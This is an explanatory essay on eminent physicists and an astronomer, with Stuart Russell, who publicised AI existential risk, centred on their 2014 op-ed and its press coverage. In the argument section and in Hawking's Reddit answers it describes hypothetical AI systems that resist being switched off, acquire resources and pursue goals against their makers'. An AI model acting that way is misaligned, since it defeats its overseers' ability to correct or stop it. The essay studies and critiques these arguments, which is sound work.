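# Eminent scientists from outside AI as early advocates of AI existential risk

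## Who were these scientists, and what were they afraid of?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. A few mathematicians and computer scientists had raised it since the 1950s, mostly to small audiences. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the astronomer Martin Rees, none of whom worked on AI, were among the best-known people who brought it to the general public in the 2010s. The group's most famous statement is an op-ed from the spring of 2014, which Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek wrote with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Rees is often listed with them but did not co-write it.

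### The people

Hawking (1942–2018) was a theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge, best known among physicists for predicting that black holes give off radiation. From 1979 to 2009 he was Lucasian Professor of Mathematics, a post Isaac Newton once held. The public knew him for *A Brief History of Time*, which spent 237 weeks on the Sunday Times bestseller list, and for the synthesised voice he used after he lost his own to motor neurone disease.

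Rees, also at Cambridge, is an astrophysicist whose interests, according to the Royal Society, range from black holes and galaxy formation to the prospects for life elsewhere. He was the society's president from 2005 to 2010 and sits in the House of Lords. He became Astronomer Royal in 1995 and kept the title for about thirty years, until the King approved a successor (*Astronomer Royal*, 2025). Walker (2003) described the post as purely honorary in the BBC profile *Sir Martin Rees*.

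Wilczek shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for his 1973 work on the force that holds atomic nuclei together. Quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, pull on each other less when they are very close, an effect called asymptotic freedom (Nobel organisation, *Frank Wilczek*). Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was probably the least famous of the four in 2014.

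Russell was the AI researcher in the group. He is a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, which about 1,200 universities have used.

The confusion about Rees is understandable because he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on its advisory board. But CSER named those three and Wilczek when it announced the op-ed, and the University of Cambridge (2014) gave the same four names in a notice of 6 May.

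### The argument

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks about as well as people. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. The first might lead to the second through an intelligence explosion, an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that did it better than people could design a better machine. That machine could design a better one still, and the improvements might come faster and faster.

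The danger of a very capable AI system comes from misalignment, a mismatch between the goals it pursues and what people want from it. Suppose an electricity company puts an AI system in charge of its grid, with the single goal of minimizing blackouts. For years this works well, as the system replaces lines before they fail and buys power ahead of cold spells. Then it begins to improve its own software, and after many rounds it can plan better than anyone at the company.

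The system can now carry out plans that it couldn't before. Blackouts become more likely if the operators switch it off, so a plan that prevents them from doing so scores better than one that doesn't. Extra computers, fuel and money help too. Survival and resources are called instrumental goals because they help with almost any final goal, so many different systems may come to pursue them. The system could also meet its final goal by leaving the grid with no customers, since such a grid never has a blackout. If it is powerful enough to do that, the company's badly chosen target has become an existential risk.

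For this scenario to happen, someone has to build human-level AI, its self-improvement has to continue, and the engineers have to miss the flaw in its goal until they can no longer fix it. A sceptic can doubt any of these steps. The scenario doesn't require anyone to build a malicious machine, or the machine to be conscious.

### Where the idea stood in early 2014

Most parts of the argument were decades old. Alan Turing, who laid the mathematical foundations of computing, argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Slate Star Codex's blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* reprints the passage next to one by I. J. Good, who called the first "ultraintelligent" machine the last invention that people would ever need to make. Rough Type's *The last invention* highlights his easily missed condition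 that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI as a field, gave a more sober warning in 1967, which Dowe quotes in *Is Stephen Hawking right to worry about artificial intelligence?*. Solomonoff saw no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future, but he thought they would arrive suddenly. Researchers might go from no practical experience of serious machine intelligence to a very intelligent machine in "a month or so", and face all its dangers unprepared.

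The part about instrumental goals came later, when Steve Omohundro, a former computer science professor at the University of Illinois, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that many kinds of advanced AI systems would converge on the same few potentially dangerous aims. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had given existential risk its usual definition in a 2002 article and was by then developing the case about AI. Russell credits both men. He summarized the danger as combining "value misalignment with increasingly capable decision-making systems", and thought the resulting problems might even be species-ending.

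In early 2014, the people working on AI existential risk would have fitted into a lecture room. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was at Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was in Berkeley, CSER was still getting started, and the Future of Life Institute was just forming around Boston. Their subject had little academic standing. Around 2007, according to a recollection on Slate Star Codex, people who raised it were usually told to come back when anyone believed it "besides random Internet crackpots". Nobody had built a human-level system, but research on general AI itself had its own society, journal and conference series, according to *Our Final Invention*, a Scientific American review of James Barrat's 2013 book on the dangers of AI.

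Computers in 2014 could beat the world chess champion, win a television quiz show and search records far faster than any person. They could not recognise objects or speech as dependably as people do, and no robot had the dexterity of a five-year-old child. This assessment comes largely from Daniel Wolpert, a Cambridge engineer who studies movement, in the three-way interview *Will robots take over the world?* (2013). Wolpert thought it "highly ambitious" to expect anything close to human creative intelligence within fifty years, but reasonable to be concerned about a time when robots could design better robots. In the same interview, the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson said she thought the fear of robots reflected people's fear of each other more than anything technical in the machines.

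### What the scientists had said before

Rees, Wilczek and Tegmark had each published on the end of the world before 2014, and all three had written about risks from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, which smashes gold nuclei together. One worry was that a violent enough collision might tip empty space into a different state, and that the change would spread through the universe at the speed of light. In 1983, when the collider was only a proposal, Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut checked this against cosmic rays, which are fast particles that occur naturally in space. They found that about 10^47 comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the past that could have affected the Earth. The collider would add about 2 × 10^11 over its lifetime, which puts the chance of disaster below about 2 in 10^36.

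Wilczek got involved by accident. In a published comment in 1999, he dismissed the idea that the collider could make black holes but said it might produce "strangelets", lumps of hypothetical "strange matter" that could in theory convert ordinary matter into more of itself. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), questions about the collider's safety still spread through the media, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, Jaffe and Busza, for a report. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physics firmly ruled out a catastrophe. Part of the evidence was that the Moon has not turned into strange matter, even though cosmic rays have produced some 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei on its surface, at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

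Tegmark came to the question in 2005, in a short paper in *Nature* with Bostrom. In the extended version, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) began by pointing out that the Earth's survival for over four billion years does not by itself show that cosmic disasters are rare. Nobody lives on a destroyed planet, so observers will always look back on a record of survival, however common destruction is.

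Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence without this bias and found it in the date of the Earth's formation. Suppose that disasters sterilise planets at random, on average once every τ years. A region of space then stays unharmed for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, few regions last long, and nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this and estimates of when habitable planets form, they calculated with 99.9% confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years. Since such collisions happen naturally at least a thousand times as often as they do in accelerators, they put the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion.

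This paper is not an early warning about AI, although Bostrom co-wrote it. It mentions robots in only one line, as a "hostile space-colonizing robot race" arriving from elsewhere, and Tegmark and Bostrom said plainly that their bound did not in general cover disasters that new human technology makes possible. The result was disputed even within those limits. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, a reply, alleges a fundamental error that invalidates the conclusions. One of its objections is that the robots would presumably colonise existing planets rather than wait aeons for one to form.

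Hawking warned about computers as early as September 2001, when the German magazine *Focus* asked him whether intelligent robots or a genetically engineered super-race was more likely to succeed mankind. The British press focused on genetics. In The Independent, *Hawking: it's time for GM people* (Carrell, 2001) reported that he wanted humans genetically engineered so that computers would not overtake them. The website KurzweilAI.net then asked Hawking for his original English text and published it in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001). He had written that genetic engineering would be slow, because one has to wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. That is twelve doublings, a factor of about 4,000, in 18 years. Hawking saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence and take over",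 and thought it urgent to connect computers directly to the brain.

A month later he gave the same answer, almost word for word, in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001), so it was evidently a settled view. His argument is thin by later standards. He based it entirely on the speed of hardware and didn't say what goals the computers would have or why they would want to take over.

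Rees published *Our Final Century* in 2003 (the publisher removed the question mark he had put at the end of the title). Most reviewers focused on his estimate that the odds were "no better than 50-50" that present civilisation would survive to 2100. Tickell, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, doubted the estimate, having more faith in human ingenuity. Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called it "pretty much guesswork". Rees told the magazine Vision, in *Our Fragile Future*, that the estimate referred to a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought human extinction unlikely. He added that he was no expert in many of the sciences involved and had tried to quote people who were.

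The book comes close to existential risk in the strict sense because it is concerned with the very long run. In the American edition, *Our Final Hour* (2003), Rees called the "post-human potential" so immense that nobody could accept human actions closing it off. AI was only a small part of this concern. He listed super-intelligent machines among the dangers, but engineered viruses frightened him far more, and he had bet $1,000 that an accidental or deliberate release of bioengineered germs would kill a million people by 2020. His newspaper summary of the case, *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003), discusses viruses and embittered loners at length but does not mention AI. The following year, in the lecture *Science in a Complex World*, he attributed the idea of runaway machine intelligence to "rather flaky futurologists" in California and said it was probably science fiction, though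 one could not be absolutely sure.

By July 2013 his view had shifted slightly. He still did not accept that machines would take over by mid-century, but in *Will robots take over the world?* he expected robots with superhuman intellect "within a few centuries". Until then he wanted people to keep them as "idiot savants", better than us at calculation but unable to outwit us. He also worried that, sooner than that, the computer networks on which everyone increasingly depended might start to behave like a single brain with goals contrary to human welfare.

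## What did the 2014 op-ed argue, and why did it become "Hawking's warning"?

The op-ed grew out of a New Year's resolution. As Tegmark (2017) recounts in *Life 3.0*, his book about the future of AI, he resolved at the start of 2014 to stop complaining about anything unless he had thought seriously about what he could do about it. He had long worried that technology was growing powerful faster than people were learning to manage it. That January he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, began planning a nonprofit. On a book tour, he also visited the AI company DeepMind in London, which Google had just bought for about $650 million. Seeing its offices full of people trying to "solve intelligence" made him feel viscerally that they might succeed.

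The organisation became the Future of Life Institute. About thirty students, professors and others from the Boston area came to its first meeting, at Tegmark's house on 15 March. They broadly agreed that the first major goal should be to make AI-safety research mainstream. Wilczek suggested starting with an op-ed, and Tegmark then recruited Hawking and Russell as co-authors. Tegmark first met Russell in a Paris café in June, after the article had come out.

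Tegmark doesn't record who wrote the first draft, only that "many edits" followed. Some of the wording may well be his. The op-ed's phrase about machines "out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders" reappears without quotation marks in his book *Life 3.0*, though he could have been reusing a colleague's line.

The New York Times and many other American newspapers turned the article down, even with Hawking's name on it, so Tegmark posted it on his Huffington Post blog. Arianna Huffington, the site's co-founder, emailed that she was "thrilled to have it" and put it at the top of the front page.

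The Hollywood thriller *Transcendence*, which opened that weekend in April, prompted the op-ed. In the film, Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher whose mind ends up on the internet, with disastrous consequences. The Huffington Post title, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), puns on the film's name. On 1 May The Independent, a British newspaper, republished the article under a headline beginning *Stephen Hawking* (2014).

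The two texts are nearly the same. Dismissing intelligent machines is potentially "our worst mistake ever" in the first and "our worst mistake in history" in the second. The British version also omits the words "not only scientists, industrialists and generals" from the original's final appeal to everyone.

### The argument, step by step

The article, which is under 600 words long, opens with its conclusion that people should not dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. Its four authors begin their case with recent progress, listing self-driving cars, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. They call these symptoms of an "IT arms race" fuelled by unprecedented investment and built on increasingly mature theory.

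The examples are evidence that AI was improving, but weaker evidence about human-level AI, because each system did a narrow range of jobs. The *Jeopardy!* computer, for instance, could not have driven a car. The op-ed gave no example of the theory and no figure for the investment, though Tegmark had seen $650 million of it in London. It simply asserted that such achievements "will probably pale" beside those of the coming decades.

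The op-ed briefly argued that because everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, tools that magnify intelligence might bring far greater benefits. It admitted that nobody could predict what people would achieve with such tools, and suggested that ending war, disease and poverty would be "high on anyone's list". The argument works better for disease than for war, since it isn't obvious that wars happen for lack of intelligence.

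Success in creating AI, the article continues, would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks." The authors sorted these risks by how soon they might arrive. The passages on the first two rely on other people's work and are the best supported in the op-ed, but neither is about existential risk. The authors noted that the United Nations and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty to ban weapons that choose their own targets, and they cited *The Second Machine Age*, by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, for the view that AI might bring both great wealth and great economic dislocation.

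The long-term part of the op-ed begins with the claim that no physical law prevents particles from forming something that computes better than a human brain. Three of the four authors were physicists, and the op-ed states this without arguing for it. The claim means only that such a machine is possible in principle, so it could be true even if nobody ever manages to build one.

The op-ed then turns to Good's intelligence explosion, adding that the writer Vernor Vinge called the result a "singularity" and that Depp's character calls it "transcendence". It cites Good for the idea but doesn't argue for it, and the phrase "as Irving Good realised" makes a conjecture sound like a discovery. The op-ed doesn't discuss the objection that each improvement might be harder to find than the last, so that the process slows and stops. It also leaves out Good's condition that the machine be docile, which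 is odd, because control is its next subject.

The op-ed asked readers to imagine a machine that outsmarts financial markets, invents faster than human researchers, manipulates political leaders and develops weapons people cannot understand. It argued that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while its long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all."

The article's central claim rests on a useful distinction between AI that someone controls and AI that no one can control. If an army sends out drones that pick their own targets, someone gave that order, and a treaty, a court or another army might stop that person from giving it again. None of these would help against a machine that no one could direct.

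But the op-ed only asserted that a machine might be like that. A system could out-invent every scientist alive and still do what its owners told it. To get from great ability to loss of control, one needs reasons to expect that the machine's goals will differ from its makers' and that it will resist correction. The usual reasons are misalignment and instrumental goals. The op-ed never uses the word "goal", though its authors could have cited Omohundro, and Bostrom was finishing a book on the whole problem.

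The op-ed is probably best remembered for its comparison with aliens. If a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, the op-ed argued, people probably wouldn't just ask it to call on arrival and promise to "leave the lights on", yet the world was treating AI in roughly that way.

The alien analogy works well in one respect, since nobody would demand proof that the aliens were hostile before preparing, or treat a few decades' notice as a reason to do nothing. But it assumes that superintelligence is coming, and roughly when, which a sceptic would dispute. In 2014 no one knew when it would arrive, or whether it would arrive at all. People also design AI systems, whereas they have no say in what aliens are like. A critic can take this as a reason for calm, since engineers could decide not to build anything dangerous. It could equally be a reason to start early,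 because the preparations might change what arrives.

The op-ed ended with the complaint that, although humanity faced potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to it, "little serious research" was going on outside four nonprofit institutes: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, CSER and the Future of Life Institute. It gave no figures for staff or money, but the complaint was fair. Tegmark later described the research of the preceding decade as mainly the work of a handful of independent thinkers who weren't professional AI researchers.

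The op-ed doesn't mention how close its authors were to these institutes. Tegmark had co-founded one of them that spring, and the op-ed was its first project. He, Hawking and Russell were also advisers to CSER. The biographies at the end list professorships, prizes and books, and in neither version do they include any of this. (The Huffington Post version also gets CSER's name wrong.)

The authors also proposed nothing specific, such as a law, a budget or a pause. They said only that everyone should ask what we can do now to improve the chances of a good outcome. This left readers to supply the specifics. The notice from Cambridge's philosophy faculty, posted by Moss (2014), called the article a call for more research, while MIT News described it as stressing "the need to spend more money" on investigating the benefits and risks.

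The article gives no date for human-level AI, and the closest it comes is the aliens' "few decades". It also gives no probability of disaster, only words like "might" and "potentially". Its conclusion is modest enough to hold without either. Tegmark argued in his book that the risk doesn't have to be high to justify a modest investment in safety research, only non-negligible, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance.

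The 2014 op-ed did not explain why a clever machine would be dangerous. It did carry the names of four distinguished people who took the question seriously. The piece depended heavily on those names, so it mattered which of them the public noticed.

### From four authors to one

The Huffington Post version listed the authors as Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and Wilczek, and some of the first bloggers to pass it on kept all four names. In a blog post of 22 April that reprinted most of the text, the blogger remarked how seldom one sees Hawking as the co-author of an opinion piece, "especially one related to a blockbuster movie." Wei, in *We should take Skynet seriously*, quoted the last two paragraphs and credited the warning to all four. (Skynet is the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.)

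The Independent's presentation of the article emphasized Hawking. The headline attributed to him a quotation about the film that ended "are we taking AI seriously enough?", but no such sentence appears in the article. The photograph's caption also named only Hawking. The line below the headline did attribute the warning to "a group of leading scientists", but readers of the web page had to reach the biographies at the end to learn who the others were. The biographies also listed Hawking first, though in this version the order was alphabetical.

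Many of the reports over the next few days followed the headline. On 2 May, the Daily Mail published *Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots might be disastrous for mankind* (Zolfagharifard, 2014), which introduced Hawking as a "Nobel Prize-winning physicist" and quoted from the op-ed as something "he wrote". Hawking never won a Nobel Prize, but his co-author Wilczek did.

Alex's Neatorama post *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls the piece "his op-ed". TheBlaze's *Stephen Hawking's Ominous Warning About Robots* (2014) mentions "three colleagues" without naming them, and uses "Hawking said" for sentences that four people wrote.

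Other reporters were more careful in the body of the story than in the headline. *Stephen Hawking says threat of artificial intelligence a real concern*, by Haynes (2014) for the news agency UPI, names all three co-authors and their fields in the second paragraph. io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* opens with "the world's most famous physicist" but soon identifies Russell as a computer scientist. Rougeau's TechRadar article, *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, also names everyone, but a few paragraphs later it refers to the group as "Hawking and Co." and then to Hawking alone, who "names four organizations".

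The engineering magazine Electronic Design handled attribution better than any of them. Its headline, *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, acknowledges the other authors, and the first paragraph names them.

Journalists were not the only ones who credited the op-ed incompletely. The Future of Humanity Institute, one of the four institutes that the op-ed praises, credited it entirely to Hawking in its own notice. The institute also described him as "citing work done by" it, although the op-ed only mentions it by name. On LessWrong, a web forum where people had been discussing AI risk for years, the thread about the Independent version is titled *Hawking on AI*. MIT News named only Tegmark, an MIT professor, although Wilczek was one too.

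Press coverage that left out Hawking's co-authors also changed the op-ed's content. The Daily Mail and TheBlaze both put robots in their headlines, although the word "robot" does not appear in the op-ed. In the op-ed, the "worst mistake in history" was dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction, but io9's headline used the phrase for AI itself. Rougeau took the phrase "the coming decades" from the sentence about Siri and self-driving cars and applied it to computers more powerful than the human brain, attributing to the op-ed a forecast it did not contain.

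In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark wrote that he rolled his eyes at the Daily Mail's headline, and that articles of this kind combine up to three misconceptions: that the worry is about machines becoming conscious, machines becoming evil, or robots. He doesn't mention in the main text that the headline was about his own op-ed, although the endnote gives the date, 2 May 2014.

His complaint was fair, but the op-ed had done little to prevent the misunderstanding. It began with a film about a human mind inside a computer and didn't explain how a machine without malice could be dangerous. Reporters who needed a reason for the danger had to supply their own, and they used killer robots because their readers already knew about them.

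How much attention the article got is harder to establish. Tegmark credits its place on the Huffington Post's front page with setting off "a wave of media coverage" that lasted until the end of 2014 and drew in technology leaders such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates. His account doesn't mention The Independent, but the May reports by the Daily Mail, TheBlaze, UPI, io9, TechRadar and Electronic Design all do, and several of them quote "worst mistake in history", a phrase found only in The Independent's version. That version, which had Hawking's name in the headline, therefore probably did more to spread the warning than Tegmark's account suggests. The wave may also have looked larger to those involved, as The Atlantic remarked at the time that few people seemed to care.

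Russell lost the most credit in the press coverage, although he was the only one of the four whose biography gave a professional reason to trust him about AI. Anyone who heard about the op-ed through TheBlaze or the Future of Humanity Institute's notice would have taken it for a physicist's opinion, and could have dismissed it for that reason without learning that a co-author of the field's standard textbook had signed it.

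Russell did speak on the radio that month, in Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014). He and the neuroscientist Christof Koch appeared as the programme's "scientist-film critics" to explain what it would take to upload a mind and what really worried them about strong AI, another name for human-level AI.

In December Hawking gave a warning that was his alone. Answering a question about the new software that helped him speak, he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race." An article in Scientific American quotes the remark but wrongly credits Tegmark with prompting it, saying that Hawking, Gates and Musk "were responding to an initiative by" him.

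## What did Hawking, Rees and Wilczek say afterwards, and where did they differ?

After his December 2014 remark to the BBC, Hawking kept speaking publicly about AI until a few months before his death in March 2018. Rees and Wilczek each published a short essay on the subject in January 2015 and returned to it later. All three expected machines to outdo people one day, but they disagreed about how soon, what was most likely to go wrong, and whether anyone could prevent it.

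### Hawking

The BBC asked Hawking about his speech system, which Intel had developed with help from SwiftKey, a British company. SwiftKey's software learned how he thought and suggested the words he might want next. Hawking said that such primitive AI had already proved very useful. But he feared a machine that could match or surpass people, because he thought it would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" while humans, limited by slow biological evolution, fell behind.

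Hawking had made much the same argument in 2001, when he relied on computers doubling their speed every 18 months. By 2014 he relied instead on machines improving themselves at an increasing rate, which is Good's intelligence explosion. But he still treated the future as a race between people and machines that the faster side wins. He didn't say why they would compete, and a machine far cleverer than people might have goals that don't require anything people have.

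The following May, Hawking spoke at a Google conference outside London. In *Hawking AI speech*, Tegmark (2015) says he thought of the talk as "A Brief History of Intelligence". Hawking predicted that computers would overtake humans within 100 years, and said that when that happened, people would need to make sure the computers' goals matched their own.

Hawking explained his views most fully that October, when he answered questions from users of the discussion website Reddit. Tegmark (2015) reprinted the answers in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, and they are much better than the remarks that made headlines.

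The first question came from someone who taught AI and kept having "The Terminator Conversation" with students. The teacher would tell them that AI has no motives or evil morality, and that the real danger is the same as with any complicated program that nobody fully understands. Such a program optimises a function that people wrote, without regard for anything else, and in unusual cases does something they did not foresee. The teacher asked whether Hawking disagreed.

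Hawking said that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He argued that a superintelligent system would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. He compared it to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project, who probably has nothing against ants but will still flood a valley with an anthill in it.

The teacher and Hawking had the same fault in mind but differed over how much damage it could do. The teacher was thinking about ordinary software, and Hawking about software with as much power over people as an engineer has over ants. His comparison explains very well why software could cause a catastrophe without hating people. But it gives no reason to expect such a gap in power, and it leaves out the fact that people, unlike ants, design the thing that would have power over them.

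In another answer, Hawking explained why he expected the gap. A user had suggested that no creature could become more intelligent than its creator. Hawking replied that humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors, and that Einstein was smarter than his parents. Neither example quite fits, because neither involves someone designing a more intelligent being. A chess program that beats its programmers would have been a better example. Hawking said the threshold to watch is the point where AI becomes better than humans at designing AI. After that, there might be an intelligence explosion, ending with machines whose intelligence exceeds ours by more than ours exceeds that of snails.

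Two other users asked why an AI system would compete with people. One of them, a biologist, pointed out that living things compete because billions of years of selection have shaped them to reproduce and spread. The biologist argued that nothing similar has shaped AI, so Hawking seemed to be treating it as a new species when it wasn't one.

Hawking accepted the premise of this objection. He wrote that a designed system can in principle have any goals, and that people should avoid assuming it will have the goals of an evolved creature. But he cited Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals and concluded that an extremely intelligent system would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources, and that people may then lose resources they need.

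This version of the argument doesn't depend on evolution, so the biologist's point no longer counts against it. It also let Hawking explain, as the op-ed had not, why a system that nobody had designed to be dangerous might still resist its owners. The word "probably" matters, because the argument applies best to a system that plans far ahead in pursuit of a single goal, and engineers might build capable systems that don't work like that.

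Hawking was more careful about timing than he had been in May. A recent graduate in AI, who saw no sign that anyone was close to a truly intelligent machine, asked whether he was worried about current developments or the distant future. Hawking said the distant future. He said AI researchers did not agree on how long human-level AI would take, so people should not trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that it would or wouldn't happen in their lifetime. Although most of his readers would not live another century, his own forecast of "within 100 years" was fairly confident by this standard.

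Despite the uncertainty, he wanted research on how to make AI beneficial to start straight away "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on," because the work might take decades. This argument is sound, provided researchers can make progress before they know what kind of machine they will be dealing with.

When asked about unemployment, Hawking raised a concern separate from losing control of AI. He said that if machines produced everything people need, the result would depend on how the wealth was distributed. Everyone could live in luxurious leisure, or most people could end up miserably poor because the machines' owners had lobbied successfully against redistribution. He thought the trend was towards the second outcome.

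In October 2016 Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a new research centre in Cambridge. His speech, published as *LCFI Launch* (Hawking, 2016), borrows heavily from the op-ed, with a few changes. He now said that AI's achievements so far would "surely", rather than "probably", pale beside those of the coming decades. He also dropped war from the list of things that AI might help to end, and added the hope of undoing some of the damage that industrialisation has done to nature.

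Another of Hawking's edits made his warning more misleading. He said that AI "could develop a will of its own", in conflict with ours. A year earlier he had explained why AI could be dangerous without a hostile will, which was the idea the teacher on Reddit had been trying to talk students out of. He was probably making the same point in fewer words, but a listener who had never heard of instrumental goals would have thought he meant a hostile machine like the one in *Terminator*.

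Hawking repeated much of this by video at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, in November 2017. In *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All*, Detrick (2017) quoted him as saying that effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the worst: "We just don't know." Hawking said people therefore could not know whether AI would help them infinitely, ignore and sideline them, or conceivably destroy them.

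That last sentence follows, almost word for word, a remark by Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. The BBC had quoted Carpenter in its December 2014 story as someone less gloomy than Hawking. Carpenter expected full artificial intelligence within a few decades and admitted that nobody could know what would follow, but he was betting that it would be a positive force. Three years later Hawking used nearly the same words in a warning. They suit either view because they list the possible outcomes without any estimate of how likely each one is.

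In Lisbon, Hawking repeated his warnings from the Cambridge speech about more immediate dangers: powerful autonomous weapons and new ways for the few to oppress the many. His remedy was now vaguer. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Dr. Stephen Hawking*, he wanted researchers to manage the technology effectively and share best practices.

Detrick also reported that Hawking had told Wired magazine a week earlier that AI would eventually replace humans. This conflicts somewhat with "We just don't know", though the paraphrase may be firmer than what Hawking said.

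AI was only one of several disasters Hawking expected. Meyer (2018), in *What the Late Stephen Hawking, Who Studied the Universe's Past, Said About Our Future*, recalled that in late 2016 Hawking gave humanity about 1,000 years on Earth, and half a year later cut this to 100. Meyer lists climate change, asteroid strikes, population growth, epidemics, and nuclear or biological war as the reasons for the shorter figure. In response, Hawking proposed settling the Moon, then Mars, and eventually planets around other stars. Colonies might well help against an asteroid, but they would be little use against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably reach them.

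Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, appeared in October 2018, seven months after his death. Its chapter on AI adds little to his earlier statements. It repeats the op-ed's warning against complacency and the ant and snail comparisons he had made on Reddit.

### Rees

In 2015 the website Edge, which used to ask scientists and writers one big question a year, asked what they thought about machines that think. Nearly 200 people answered. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* shows that the question's preamble quoted Hawking's remark to the BBC and connected superintelligence with the title of Rees's book *Our Final Hour*. This gave Rees rather too much credit, since the book was far more about engineered viruses than computers.

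Rees's own answer, *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), was less alarmed than the preamble. It began with the disagreement among those who think about AI. Some believed the field already needed guidelines for "responsible innovation", as synthetic biology did, while others found the most-discussed scenarios too futuristic to worry about. He thought the two camps disagreed about how fast machines would advance but agreed on the direction. Few people, he wrote, doubted that machines would surpass more and more human abilities, though the cautious expected this to take centuries rather than decades.

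He then argued that the difference hardly matters on an astronomer's timescale, because the Earth has billions of years ahead of it and even a few centuries is less than a millionth of that. Chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of a living brain, and human brains may already be close to the limit. Computers don't have this constraint or need a biosphere, and space might suit them better than the Earth does. He concluded that human thought, which has lasted some tens of thousands of years, will prove to be a brief prelude to the thinking of machines.

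This argument doesn't settle the disagreement between the two camps. Whether superhuman machines arrive in thirty years or three hundred makes no difference to the history of the galaxy, but it matters a great deal to what a government or a university should do now. The two camps also disagree about more than timing. Someone could be sure that machines will one day outthink people in every respect and still doubt that the machines will have goals of their own, or that people will be unable to correct them.

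Rees counted himself among those who wanted guidelines and also, it seems, among the cautious who expected a long wait. These positions are reasonably compatible, because the earliest danger he described was fairly near. A "hyper computer" might give whoever controlled it dominance over international finance and strategy, and he saw this as differing only in degree from what hedge funds were already doing with mathematical trading.

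He then asked whether a machine that developed "a mind of its own" would stay docile (Good's word again) or go rogue. If it could get into the internet and the everyday devices connected to it, he said, it could manipulate the rest of the world. Its goals might have nothing to do with human wishes, or it might treat people as an encumbrance. In 2013 Rees had worried that computer networks might start to act like a single brain, whereas here a separate machine gets its power through them.

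Rees spent only one paragraph of his essay on this warning, and ended it with a happier alternative in which people merge with computers. The rest of the essay is more prediction than warning. Hawking had told the BBC that people "would be superseded", and meant it as a disaster, whereas Rees expected the same thing but mostly sounded impressed.

The difference affects what counts as an existential risk. If machines replace people and come to understand the universe far better than we ever could, one might say that humanity's future has been lost, or that it has passed to the machines. Rees gave some support to the second view when he wrote that once robots can observe and interpret their surroundings as well as we do, we will have no more reason to dismiss them as zombies than to dismiss other people that way.

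But Rees wasn't sure that the successors would be us. In 2018, the year he published *On the Future*, the journalist Denise Chow asked him whether humans redesigned by technology would still be human. He expected "secular intelligent design" to produce beings with greater abilities than ours within a few centuries, whereas Darwinian selection would need a few thousand centuries to produce a new species. He did not know to what extent these beings would be flesh and blood or electronic. When asked about copying a human brain into a machine, he replied with a question: if someone told you that they had copied your brain, "would you be happy to be destroyed?" (Mind Matters, 2018).

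Rees's timescale has hardly changed since 2013, when he expected robots with superhuman intellect "within a few centuries". In Futurism's *Eminent Astrophysicist Issues a Dire Warning on AI and Alien Life*, he thought it "quite likely" that machines would have taken over within a few centuries. He also said that robots would make the journeys beyond the solar system, which take too long for mortals. His view changed more between 2004, when he called runaway machine intelligence probably science fiction, and 2013.

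His earlier work shows most clearly how he ranks AI against other dangers. In 2003 he was much more afraid of engineered viruses than of machines, and in 2013 he thought trouble with computer networks would come sooner than trouble with robots. The Edge essay doesn't put AI above either, and it mentions biotechnology once, as another field that needs guidelines.

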